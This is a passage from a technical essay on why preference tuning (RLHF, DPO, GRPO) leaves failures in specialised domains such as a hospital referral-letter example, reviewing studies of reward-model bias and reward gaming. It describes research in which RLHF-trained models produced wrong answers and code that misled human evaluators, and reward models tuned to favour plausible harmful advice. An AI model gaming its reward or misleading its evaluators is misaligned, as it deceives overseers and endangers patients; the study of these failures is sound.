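# What preference tuning leaves unfixed: residual failures after RLHF in specialised domains

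## How preference tuning works and what counts as a residual failure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to score well with the reward model. RLHF is one kind of preference tuning, which covers any training on judgements of which of two or more answers is better, with or without a separate reward model. Developers apply preference tuning after a model has learned to continue text by training on very large amounts of writing. Companies now use preference-tuned models in medicine, law, finance and enterprise software, where the answers people like do not always meet the needs of the task.

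In the invented example we use throughout, a hospital has a language model turn a patient's notes into a referral letter to a specialist. The letter must name the finding that makes the referral urgent. It must also be a record with fixed fields (patient number, reason for referral, findings, medication, urgency), because the hospital's software files it automatically. One patient's notes run to four pages about a persistent cough, and on the third page a radiologist reports a two-centimetre nodule in the left lung. The hospital's supplier tunes the model on graders' choices between pairs of letters, and the graders prefer the new letters because they are clearer, politer and better organised. But some of the new letters leave out the nodule, and others open with a courteous sentence before the first field, so the software cannot read them.

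### From example letters to a score

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) takes the method OpenAI used to train its 2022 InstructGPT model as the canonical recipe. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers in the first stage, 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the final optimisation.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example answers, here notes paired with finished letters, and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the example. Most of the format comes from this stage. According to Lambert, preference tuning then works largely on style and on subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. He rejects the popular view that post-training only changes how a model presents what it already knows. The difference between the stages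 matters for the hospital because omitting a nodule from a letter is not a problem of style.

The next step is to collect comparison data. The model writes two letters from the same notes, and a grader picks one. SFT adjusts the model token by token, whereas a comparison records only which whole letter the grader preferred, not which sentence decided the choice.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

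$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the notes), $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers (the letters), and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a grader prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A letter that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the graders' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen letter and $y_r$ the rejected one.

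This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change its predictions. A high score therefore means that a letter ranks above others on whatever mixture of qualities influenced the graders, but the letter may still be unfit to send.

### What the optimisation does to the model

With a score in hand, the developer changes the language model so that its answers score higher, while holding it near its starting point:

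$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability in the frozen starting model, normally the SFT model. $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the tuned model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the starting model, even where moving away would increase the reward.

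Developers approach this maximum by trial and adjustment. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, the model writes a letter, the reward model scores it, and an extra network estimates what score to expect. The update raises the probability of letters that beat the estimate, lowers that of letters that fall short, and clips each step so that no single batch moves the model too far. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the extra network. It samples a group of $G$ letters from the same notes and compares each with the group:

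$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

A positive $A_i$ makes letter $i$ more likely. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, shows that in a group of 16 with one success, the successful answer then receives an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the rest by a full point or by a tenth of a point. Noise in the grading therefore counts for as much as a real success. The recipe drops the division in a stage where another language model gives the grades.

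GRPO does not change the model when all letters in a group get the same score, because every $A_i$ is then zero. If sixteen letters all omit the nodule and score alike, training on them does not correct the omission.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. Write the KL term as an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, flip the sign so that the maximisation becomes a minimisation, and divide by $\beta$. What remains is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$, which is the logarithm of $\pi$ divided by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. That product does not sum to one over all possible answers, so divide it by its own sum, $Z(x)$. The expression is now a KL divergence between $\pi$ and a proper probability distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions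 are equal, so the best model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words: take the starting probability of each answer, multiply it by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, and rescale.

Suppose the starting model writes only two letters from the cough notes. One is plain and names the nodule (probability 80%, score 1). The other is polished and omits the nodule (probability 20%, mistakenly scored one point higher, at 2). The optimum gives the polished letter a probability of 40% at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 93% at $\beta = 0.25$, so at the two lower values the scoring mistake makes the omission the more common outcome.

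If the two letters have equal scores, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their odds stay at four to one for every value of $\beta$. Wherever the reward does not distinguish a good answer from a bad one, theoretically optimal tuning keeps the starting model's error rate between them. Real training only approximates the optimum, and side effects can push the odds either way. Under the formula, a letter that the starting model would never write also still has probability zero after tuning.

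### The route without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same optimum from the comparison data alone. Solve the last formula for the reward and it becomes $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, since both letters answer the same notes. The loss for one pair is then

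$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen letter more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. It uses no separate model to score letters, and the language model writes no new ones during training. DPO takes less compute and is simpler than PPO or GRPO, and many open models use it.

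The DPO loss constrains little beyond the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) proves that the preferred answer's probability goes to 1 when the SFT loss falls to zero, whereas a DPO loss falling to zero requires only that the rejected answer's probability go to 0. Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one further, and that the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. In the hospital example, such an answer would be a third kind of letter that no grader has seen. He adds that nobody knows well how much harm this does.

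DPO can also over-optimise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Rafailov and colleagues in which real quality fell while DPO's training objective kept improving, as happens in methods with a reward model. This sometimes happened before the end of a single pass through the data.

### Learned rewards in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 post-training relied mainly on a learned reward. Developers now also use checkable rewards, where a program compares a mathematical answer with the known result or runs code against tests. The Allen Institute for AI's 2024 Tülu 3 recipe used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable rewards. The final training stage for DeepSeek's R1 combined checkable rewards with reward models. The developers of the leading commercial models have not published their full recipes, as Lambert points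 out, so the clearest evidence comes from open projects.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute, trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The team made the preference pairs without human graders. For many pairs, they took the chosen answer from a large model (Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters) and the rejected one from a very small model of the same family (0.6 billion), assuming that the larger model answers better. For others, they used a GPT model to judge the answers.

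Both methods favoured long answers. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models tuned on such data grew verbose. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for direct answers, the team therefore limited the length difference in chat and multi-turn pairs to 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on mathematics benchmarks after DPO, but the team's own testers almost always preferred it, and it was stronger after the reinforcement learning that followed. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that, at least in the smaller model, short answers made better use of the limited text window in that last stage. They also found that more preference data did not always help. Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics benchmark were still rising when the other two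 began to fall.

The model had learned a bias from the preference pairs, and the team removed it because they had looked for it. The filter checks only length, so it would pass a pair of equally short referral letters that both omit the nodule.

In Olmo 3's final training stage, a program checks answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts, and an instruction-following answer is rewarded only if it meets every constraint. A language model still judges open-ended chat. The team removed the KL penalty for this stage and saw no over-optimisation as a result. The formula for the optimum assumes that penalty, so it does not describe this stage.

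To build Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues trained an open model of 106 billion parameters in eight stages: SFT; reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following; three stages of tool use; and RLHF. They ordered the stages by how easily a model can game the reward, meaning raise the score without doing the task better. RLHF came last because its learned reward is the easiest to game, and a short, late stage gives the model less time to exploit it. The order does not protect what the model learned earlier, since each stage changes the same parameters.

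They call the last stage RLHF, although they used an existing open reward model and collected no new human judgements. In failed trials, training on an unfiltered set of prompts damaged coding and instruction following, and a more varied set raised the reward slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also excluded instruction-following and tool-use prompts from this stage because the reward model could not reliably assess whether an answer met complex constraints. A request for a referral letter with fixed fields and a mandatory finding is a prompt of this kind.

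### Residual, persisting and new failures

A residual failure is any failure on the deployment task that is present after preference tuning, whatever its origin. The standard is performance on that task, so a letter that omits the nodule is a residual failure even if every grader liked it. A stiff, ugly letter that names the nodule and files correctly does not count as one.

Some residual failures were present before preference tuning. A failure persists if the SFT model left out the nodule from these notes and the tuned model does too. It is new if the SFT model wrote a clean record and the tuned model adds a courteous sentence before it. Telling the two apart requires the SFT model's output on the same notes. Comparing totals is not enough, because ten bad letters before tuning and ten after may be for different patients.

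Code generation provides a real example of a similar failure, though with a different kind of training. *RLPF* (2026) rewards a code-writing model for measured performance instead of human preference. The training reduced compile and run failures, but the remaining failures included programs that violated the required interface, especially when the prompt contained a complete source file and the model returned only the body of one function. The test system cannot use such an answer even if its logic is sound. Whether these failures were already present in the starting model or arose in training matters in practice, because returning to the starting model would remove only those that arose in training.

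### Three causes

A residual failure can arise because the preference data did not reflect a requirement. Graders compare letters on a screen without running the filing software, so they have no reason to mark down a sentence before the first field and may even find it friendly. In other pairs, both letters omit the nodule, so the grader chooses between them on other grounds. As Lambert describes, developers assume that the preferences of paid graders in a controlled setting can stand in for what later users want. When those preferences don't reflect the requirement, neither a better reward model nor a different value of $\beta$ can supply it.

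In other cases the graders did their part and the reward model failed to learn from it. Perhaps a few hundred choices turned on a missing finding, but polish and length predicted the remaining tens of thousands well enough. The trouble can also stay hidden until the language model changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training comparisons and how well it does so on the answers that the tuned model produces. As tuning moves the letters towards styles that were rare in the data, the score becomes guesswork. (The next section takes up why reward models miss errors that specialists see.)

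Optimisation itself can also do damage, even when the reward model is accurate on average. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, defines the error $\varepsilon = \hat r - u$ as the difference between the learned reward $\hat r$ and the true usefulness $u$. Optimisation tends to concentrate on answers where $\varepsilon$ is large and positive. The formula for the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(u/\beta)$ and $\exp(\varepsilon/\beta)$, so at $\beta = 0.25$ an overestimate of one point raises an answer's odds about 55-fold. A few badly overrated answers can therefore come to dominate while the average error on the old comparisons stays small. Even without such overrating, DPO can shift probability to answers outside its data, and a preference stage can erode a skill that its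 prompts never exercise.

These causes overlap, and Lambert calls it an open question which training errors lead to which failures. A requirement that is absent from the data, or that the reward model ignores, tends to produce persisting failures, because responses that meet it score the same as those that don't, and tuning leaves their relative odds unchanged. The omission produces new failures when the requirement conflicts with something the graders reward, as the fixed fields conflict with courtesy. Damage from optimisation is new by definition, and lighter tuning should cause less of it.

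### Why a true alignment claim is compatible with many failures

The hospital's supplier makes an alignment claim when it says that tuning brought the model closer to what people want. The claim rests on a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Suppose the graders prefer the tuned model's letter for 70 patients out of 100, and 12 of the tuned letters omit the decisive finding. Both figures can be correct, because the win rate measures how the tuned letters compare with the old model's, not how many of them fail. If the old model omitted the finding for the same 12 patients, the comparison could not have exposed the problem, because both letters in each of those pairs lacked it.

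*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that when a proxy improves, the target behaviour may improve, stagnate or decline, depending on the data, the objective and the test. It also argues that developers should measure any divergence between the two rather than assume that stronger optimisation always causes one.

Rufus-Air's last stage comes close to the case of stagnation. With another language model as judge, its win rate against an older GPT-4 model on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Over the same stage, its score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, rose only from 80.0 to 80.7. In the published comparison with other models, a separate IFBench evaluation that counts an answer only if it meets every instruction in the prompt, the finished model scored 76.9, which means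 it broke at least one instruction on roughly 23% of prompts.

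## Why reward models miss errors that specialists see

A reward model learns from graders' choices, so an error can affect the model only if it changes those choices. In a specialised domain, an error often changes few of them because most graders do not notice it.

Take again the plain letter that names the nodule (the correct one) and the polished letter that omits it (the wrong one). Suppose that graders who notice the omission prefer the correct letter 90% of the time. Those who miss it prefer the correct letter only 40% of the time, because the wrong one reads better. If a share $q$ of the graders notices, the correct letter wins this share of comparisons:

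$$P = 0.9q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.5q$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is $\log(P/(1-P))$, where $P$ is the share of comparisons the correct letter wins. If every grader notices the omission, the correct letter wins 90% of comparisons and scores 2.20 points higher. If half of them notice, it wins 65% and leads by 0.62. If 20% notice, the two letters tie, and below that the reward model ranks the wrong letter higher. If 10% notice, the correct letter wins 45% of comparisons and the gap is about −0.20.

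More comparisons from the same graders would only make the estimate of −0.20 more precise. A majority vote makes matters worse: if three graders drawn at random judge each pair, the correct letter wins only about 43% of the time. Testing the reward model against new choices from the same graders won't reveal the problem either, because the model predicts those choices correctly.

Optimisation can enlarge the effect of a gap as small as −0.20. If the SFT model omits the nodule in 20% of its letters, the formula for the optimum gives an omission rate of 36% at $\beta = 0.25$ and 65% at $\beta = 0.1$.

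### Graders who had time to check

The example treats $q$ as fixed, but RLHF could also lower it by making the model's errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for this effect in two models of 7 billion parameters each, which are small and old by today's standards.

In the reading task, a Llama 2 model received passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model wrote Python solutions to algorithmic problems. The team first trained each model on examples and then applied PPO. For reading, they tried two learned reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming,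 they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they automatically gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A pilot had shown that people checking programs rely on a few simple tests.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. The team paid more for correct verdicts.

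| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

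Correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the first set-up, the readers' verdicts after RLHF were less accurate than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the results.

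Wen and colleagues also found that, after RLHF, the models' wrong answers to reading questions had more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of the reading result to the training code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. The language model could therefore seldom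 work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so there was little to reward besides a persuasive argument. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of answers.

They then repeated the version with general chat preferences, using a newer Llama model and prompts that asked for the reasoning before the answer. They also gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. In another run, they kept the newer model and prompts but again cut the passage short for the language model and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the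 task, while the newer model or the new prompts were enough to stop the original pattern.

Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team considers the reward models' flaws an intrinsic part of the design. In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, the team argues that human judges short of time cannot check a long text either, and that developers with little computing power do cut their inputs. The team adds that it never prompted the models to deceive human evaluators or rewarded them for doing so. It stands by the word "unintended" but grants that intentionality is a matter of degree.

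The critique does not change the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers after this training, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human measurements. But the original paper presents its set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline and, according to the critique, never mentions the cuts, so the reading figures are weak evidence of what RLHF does when both models can see the source. The programming result is less open to this criticism. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem statements. The critics did not rerun that training, but in the LessWrong version they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

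The disputed set-up is a realistic hazard for the hospital. A 482-token limit leaves about one page of text, but the nodule appears on the third page of the notes. A supplier that cuts the notes to this length removes the finding before either model can use it, and the reward model then scores the letters on their prose.

### What a ranking leaves out

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that training on graders' choices can end far from the best model available, even if every grader is a specialist who reads all the notes and never makes a mistake. This is because a ranking records which answer is better but not by how much.

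An example adapted from theirs, with invented figures, shows the difficulty. A model has three habits for writing letters: summarising briefly, copying out the measurements, and cautiously mentioning every abnormal finding. The table shows how useful each habit is in three kinds of case.

| Case | Summary | Measurements | Cautious letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common case 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Common case 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
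| Rare case | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Earlier work showed that if the model cannot tell the cases apart and must give the same kind of response in all of them, standard RLHF selects the option that would win a Borda count. With three options, this voting rule gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. The summary gets four points, the cautious letter three and the measurements two, so RLHF selects the summary, although the cautious letter is more useful overall.

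A better algorithm would not solve this. If the cautious letter's usefulness were only 0.1 in every case, it would still come second each time, so the rankings would be identical to those in the table. But the summary would then actually be the best choice, by 2.0 to 0.3. An algorithm that receives only rankings cannot distinguish the two situations, so any single policy it selects will be wrong in at least one of them.

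The general proof describes a language model as a fixed set $\mathcal{S}$ of "circuits", meaning ways of answering that it acquired before post-training, together with a rule that assigns each query to a circuit. Post-training can change the assignment but cannot add circuits. The possible queries far outnumber both the circuits and the model's internal representations, so the model cannot give every query its own ideal treatment. Each answer has a numerical usefulness, and the graders supply unlimited, error-free rankings on request. For every such model and every training algorithm, Zhao and colleagues show that some definition of usefulness exists for which

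$$\frac{\text{average usefulness of the best reachable model}}{\text{average usefulness of the trained model}} \;\geq\; \Omega\big(\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}\big)$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means that the ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits, up to a constant factor.

Real choices are noisy, and Bradley-Terry uses that noise by treating a 90% win rate as a larger gap than a 55% one. Zhao and colleagues argue that the noise supplies the missing information only if choice rates depend on usefulness in a consistent way that the developer knows in advance. They also prove a second version of the result in which noisy choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with usefulness itself in place of its exponential. The guaranteed loss then grows with $|\mathcal{S}|$ rather than its square root, partly because this version also allows some queries to be inherently harder than others.

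The grader example shows why the condition is hard to meet in a specialised domain. The correct letter's 45% depends on how many graders noticed the omission, not on how much harm it could do. The reward model penalises a missing nodule and a missing middle initial equally if the two omissions are equally hard to spot and the letters read equally well.

The theorem proves that every algorithm has a bad case, but it doesn't estimate how common such cases are, in medicine or anywhere else. It also provides no way to count the circuits in a real language model, so it can't be used to calculate a figure for any product. It assumes training on rankings alone, whereas the recipes for Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air also use example answers and checkable rewards. Adding a small number of numerical ratings, proportional to $\log^2|\mathcal{S}|$, allows an existing voting method to keep the loss within a constant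 factor. These ratings could be as simple as flags on especially poor answers.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether graders would mark down a cautious habit. For 50 questions from mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, they paired two correct answers, one direct and one in which the model went back to check or revise its steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human grader, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. That fits the theory, because checking is a slight drawback on easy questions and a large benefit on hard ones. But the test used only one language model as a judge, and none of the pairs contained a wrong final answer.

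### What the scores respond to

These results concern the information that reaches a reward model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures of what a reward model has learned from its data and applies them to two small reward models of 435 million parameters from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The first was trained on datasets for general language tasks such as summarisation. The second was also trained on a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful one.

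Feature imprint is the number of points that a feature adds to the score. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, among them eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that the training was not meant to reward. The team then fitted a regression:

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

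Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t_i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, $\alpha_i$ absorbs the effect of the prompt, $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error, and $\beta_\tau$ is the imprint. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first reward model to 2.09 in the second. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the preference data weakened this spoiler but did not remove it. If the hospital's reward model behaved the same way, it would still give a letter a higher score just for being eloquent.

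Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the human rejected. *SEAL* reports 26% for the second reward model. Its abstract applies this figure to the parts of the dataset where a language model disagreed with the human choices, but the calculation in the body divides by all the pairs, so the 26% refers to the whole Anthropic dataset. The same calculation gives 43% for the first reward model. In about 8% of pairs, the first model ranked the answers as the human did and the second ranked them the other way.

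Disagreements between GPT-4 Turbo and the human choices help explain the 26%. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human's in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as the human did, but in only 34% of those that both ranked against the human. Revel and colleagues conclude that noise in the dataset accounts for part of the resistance. Unfamiliar material cannot be the main cause, because the second reward model had been trained on this dataset.

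In a specialised domain, the resistance score can rise when a reward model overrides a correct label. If only one grader in ten notices a missing finding, that grader's choice looks like noise beside the other nine. Overriding it raises the score, just as overriding a careless click does. Distinguishing the two cases requires a specialist to judge which label was right.

The third measure, alignment robustness, shows how rewriting the texts to change their features affects the scores. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone often made the reward model disagree more with human choices.

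Developers have since built much stronger reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models: three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute and an older one from OpenAssistant. At the time of the study, one of the Skywork models ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

The length test used three answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions: a short correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words), and a padded correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the short and padded correct answers to the incorrect one equally often. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but favoured the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models erred the other way and too often ranked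 a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the earlier bias towards length, and the audit suggests that they overcorrected. A bias against length would lower the score of a referral letter that is long because the patient has many relevant findings.

Another test put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before an answer. Fein and colleagues reason that a competent reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. But all five models tended to score a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the hedge came before the correct answer.

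Specialists often have to express doubt. A scan can show that a nodule is suspicious without showing what it is, and a good letter reports that uncertainty. If the hospital's reward model shares this bias towards certainty, it will favour a letter that states a diagnosis outright. The audit used mathematics and general knowledge questions, so it does not show how strong the bias is on clinical text.

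Fein and colleagues also report that reward models favour answers that agree with the user, are influenced by the order of the options, and score some language models' writing styles above others. (A later section on broken formats covers the similar bias towards lists and bold text.) A simple adjustment inside the reward model reduced the biases of length, hedging and order, but those of agreement and style persisted.

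### One score for readers with different needs

A bias in a reward model causes fewer problems when all readers want roughly the same thing. A lung specialist, a family doctor and a patient need different letters about the same nodule. The request usually makes clear who will read the letter, and the reward model has to rank the possible letters for that reader.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models do this. They took 1,097 prompts from existing datasets in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four answers to each, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four answers and wrote a new request for each, designed so that only that answer fits. In a set about the definition of armed robbery, a terse, formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition,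 and a long, chatty one with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community workshop. Zhou and Li also used two paraphrases of each request to test whether a reward model's ranking depends on the wording.

The best of 24 reward models chose the fitting answer over a misfit in 69.97% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It ranked the fitting answer first among all four only 49.27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The second figure is more relevant to training, because optimisation moves the model towards whichever answer scores highest. If one of the three misfits outscores the fitting answer, the model moves towards that misfit even if the fitting answer outscores the other two.

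DPO does not avoid the problem, because the probabilities of a DPO-trained model imply a reward. Zhou and Li compared the separate reward model of Tülu 3 with the implicit reward of its DPO version, both with 8 billion parameters. The reward model was right in 62.7% of pairs and the implicit reward in 55.4%.

In this benchmark, an answer counts as "right" because of how the benchmark was built. Language models wrote and vetted nearly everything. The team inspected a random 20% of the sets by hand and also checked that the mathematics and code answers were correct. The scores therefore measure how well a reward model matches an answer to its reader, and a model that did well could still miss a factual error. Still, a model that often confuses requests for technical detail with requests for lay explanations is a poor judge of letters to specialists.

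### When developers tune the reward model on domain data

A hospital supplier might take a strong general reward model and tune it further on medical comparisons. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, show how far the effects of a small set of specialised comparisons can extend. They tuned two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for advice, either all medical or all financial. Each pair contained one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer, and they deliberately labelled the harmful one as preferred.

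They then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, written by a different language model so that a quirk of style could not explain the result. The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful answer higher. The politeness column shows the results of a control trained only on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one.

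| Test domain | Before tuning | Politeness control | Harmful medical pairs | Harmful financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 22.2% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight domains | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 95.5% instead of 97.6% for the financial pairs.) The harmful preference thus spread well beyond the training domain. It spread less to broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 16.9% of pairs after the medical training and 36.9% after the financial training.

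The problem was hard to see from RewardBench 2 scores. The overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and to 79.0 after the financial training, still above the 77.9 of the untouched Qwen-based model. The safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 85.3 and 89.8 respectively, but a reader who saw only these figures might still consider the reward model safe. Puri and Prakash infer that the training taught the reward model to favour plausible bad advice in particular rather than harmful text in general. This is also the kind of error a lay grader is most likely to miss.

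They also examined how the reward models represent answers. A reward model of this type represents an answer as a list of numbers at its last token, multiplies them by a set of weights and adds up the results. The score therefore depends on the angle between the representation and the weights. Before tuning, the representations of sound and harmful answers were 27.6° apart on average. Tuning reduced this to about 3.5° to 4°, in the politeness control as well as in the harmful versions. The average lead of sound advice in the control shrank accordingly, from 37 points to 3. Harmful training pairs then turned the two groups past each other by roughly another degree, which reversed the ranking. Most of the narrowing had happened by step 10 of 63, before the reversal. RewardBench 2 counts only which answer scores highest, so a shrinking lead does not lower the result until the order changes.

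The reversal is an extreme case because every training label was wrong, whereas in the grader example, with 10% noticing, 55% of the choices would be wrong. Nearly all the configurations were run only once, both reward models come from one developer, and language models wrote all the advice. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model against the altered reward models, so they have not shown that the harmful preference would reach users. They did use DPO to train the underlying language models directly on the same pairs. This raised the share of pairs in which the Llama model gave the harmful answer the higher probability from 24.8% to between 66.8% and 71.2%, but raised the Qwen model's share only from 22.5% to about 30%.

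The politeness control is closer to what the hospital's supplier might do in good faith. Nobody trained that reward model to favour harm, yet it scored the harmful answer higher in more than a fifth of the medical test pairs. When Puri and Prakash tuned all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, the rate across the eight domains rose from 9.5% to about 19.4%. They found that the politer answers in the control pairs also tended to be less specific. They suggest that this may explain the result, because the harmful test answers were also the more reassuring ones. In one control pair, a user asks about headaches that come on every afternoon at work. The preferred answer offers sympathy and recommends water and short breaks, while the rejected one names caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes.

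## Boilerplate: how generic text comes to dominate answers

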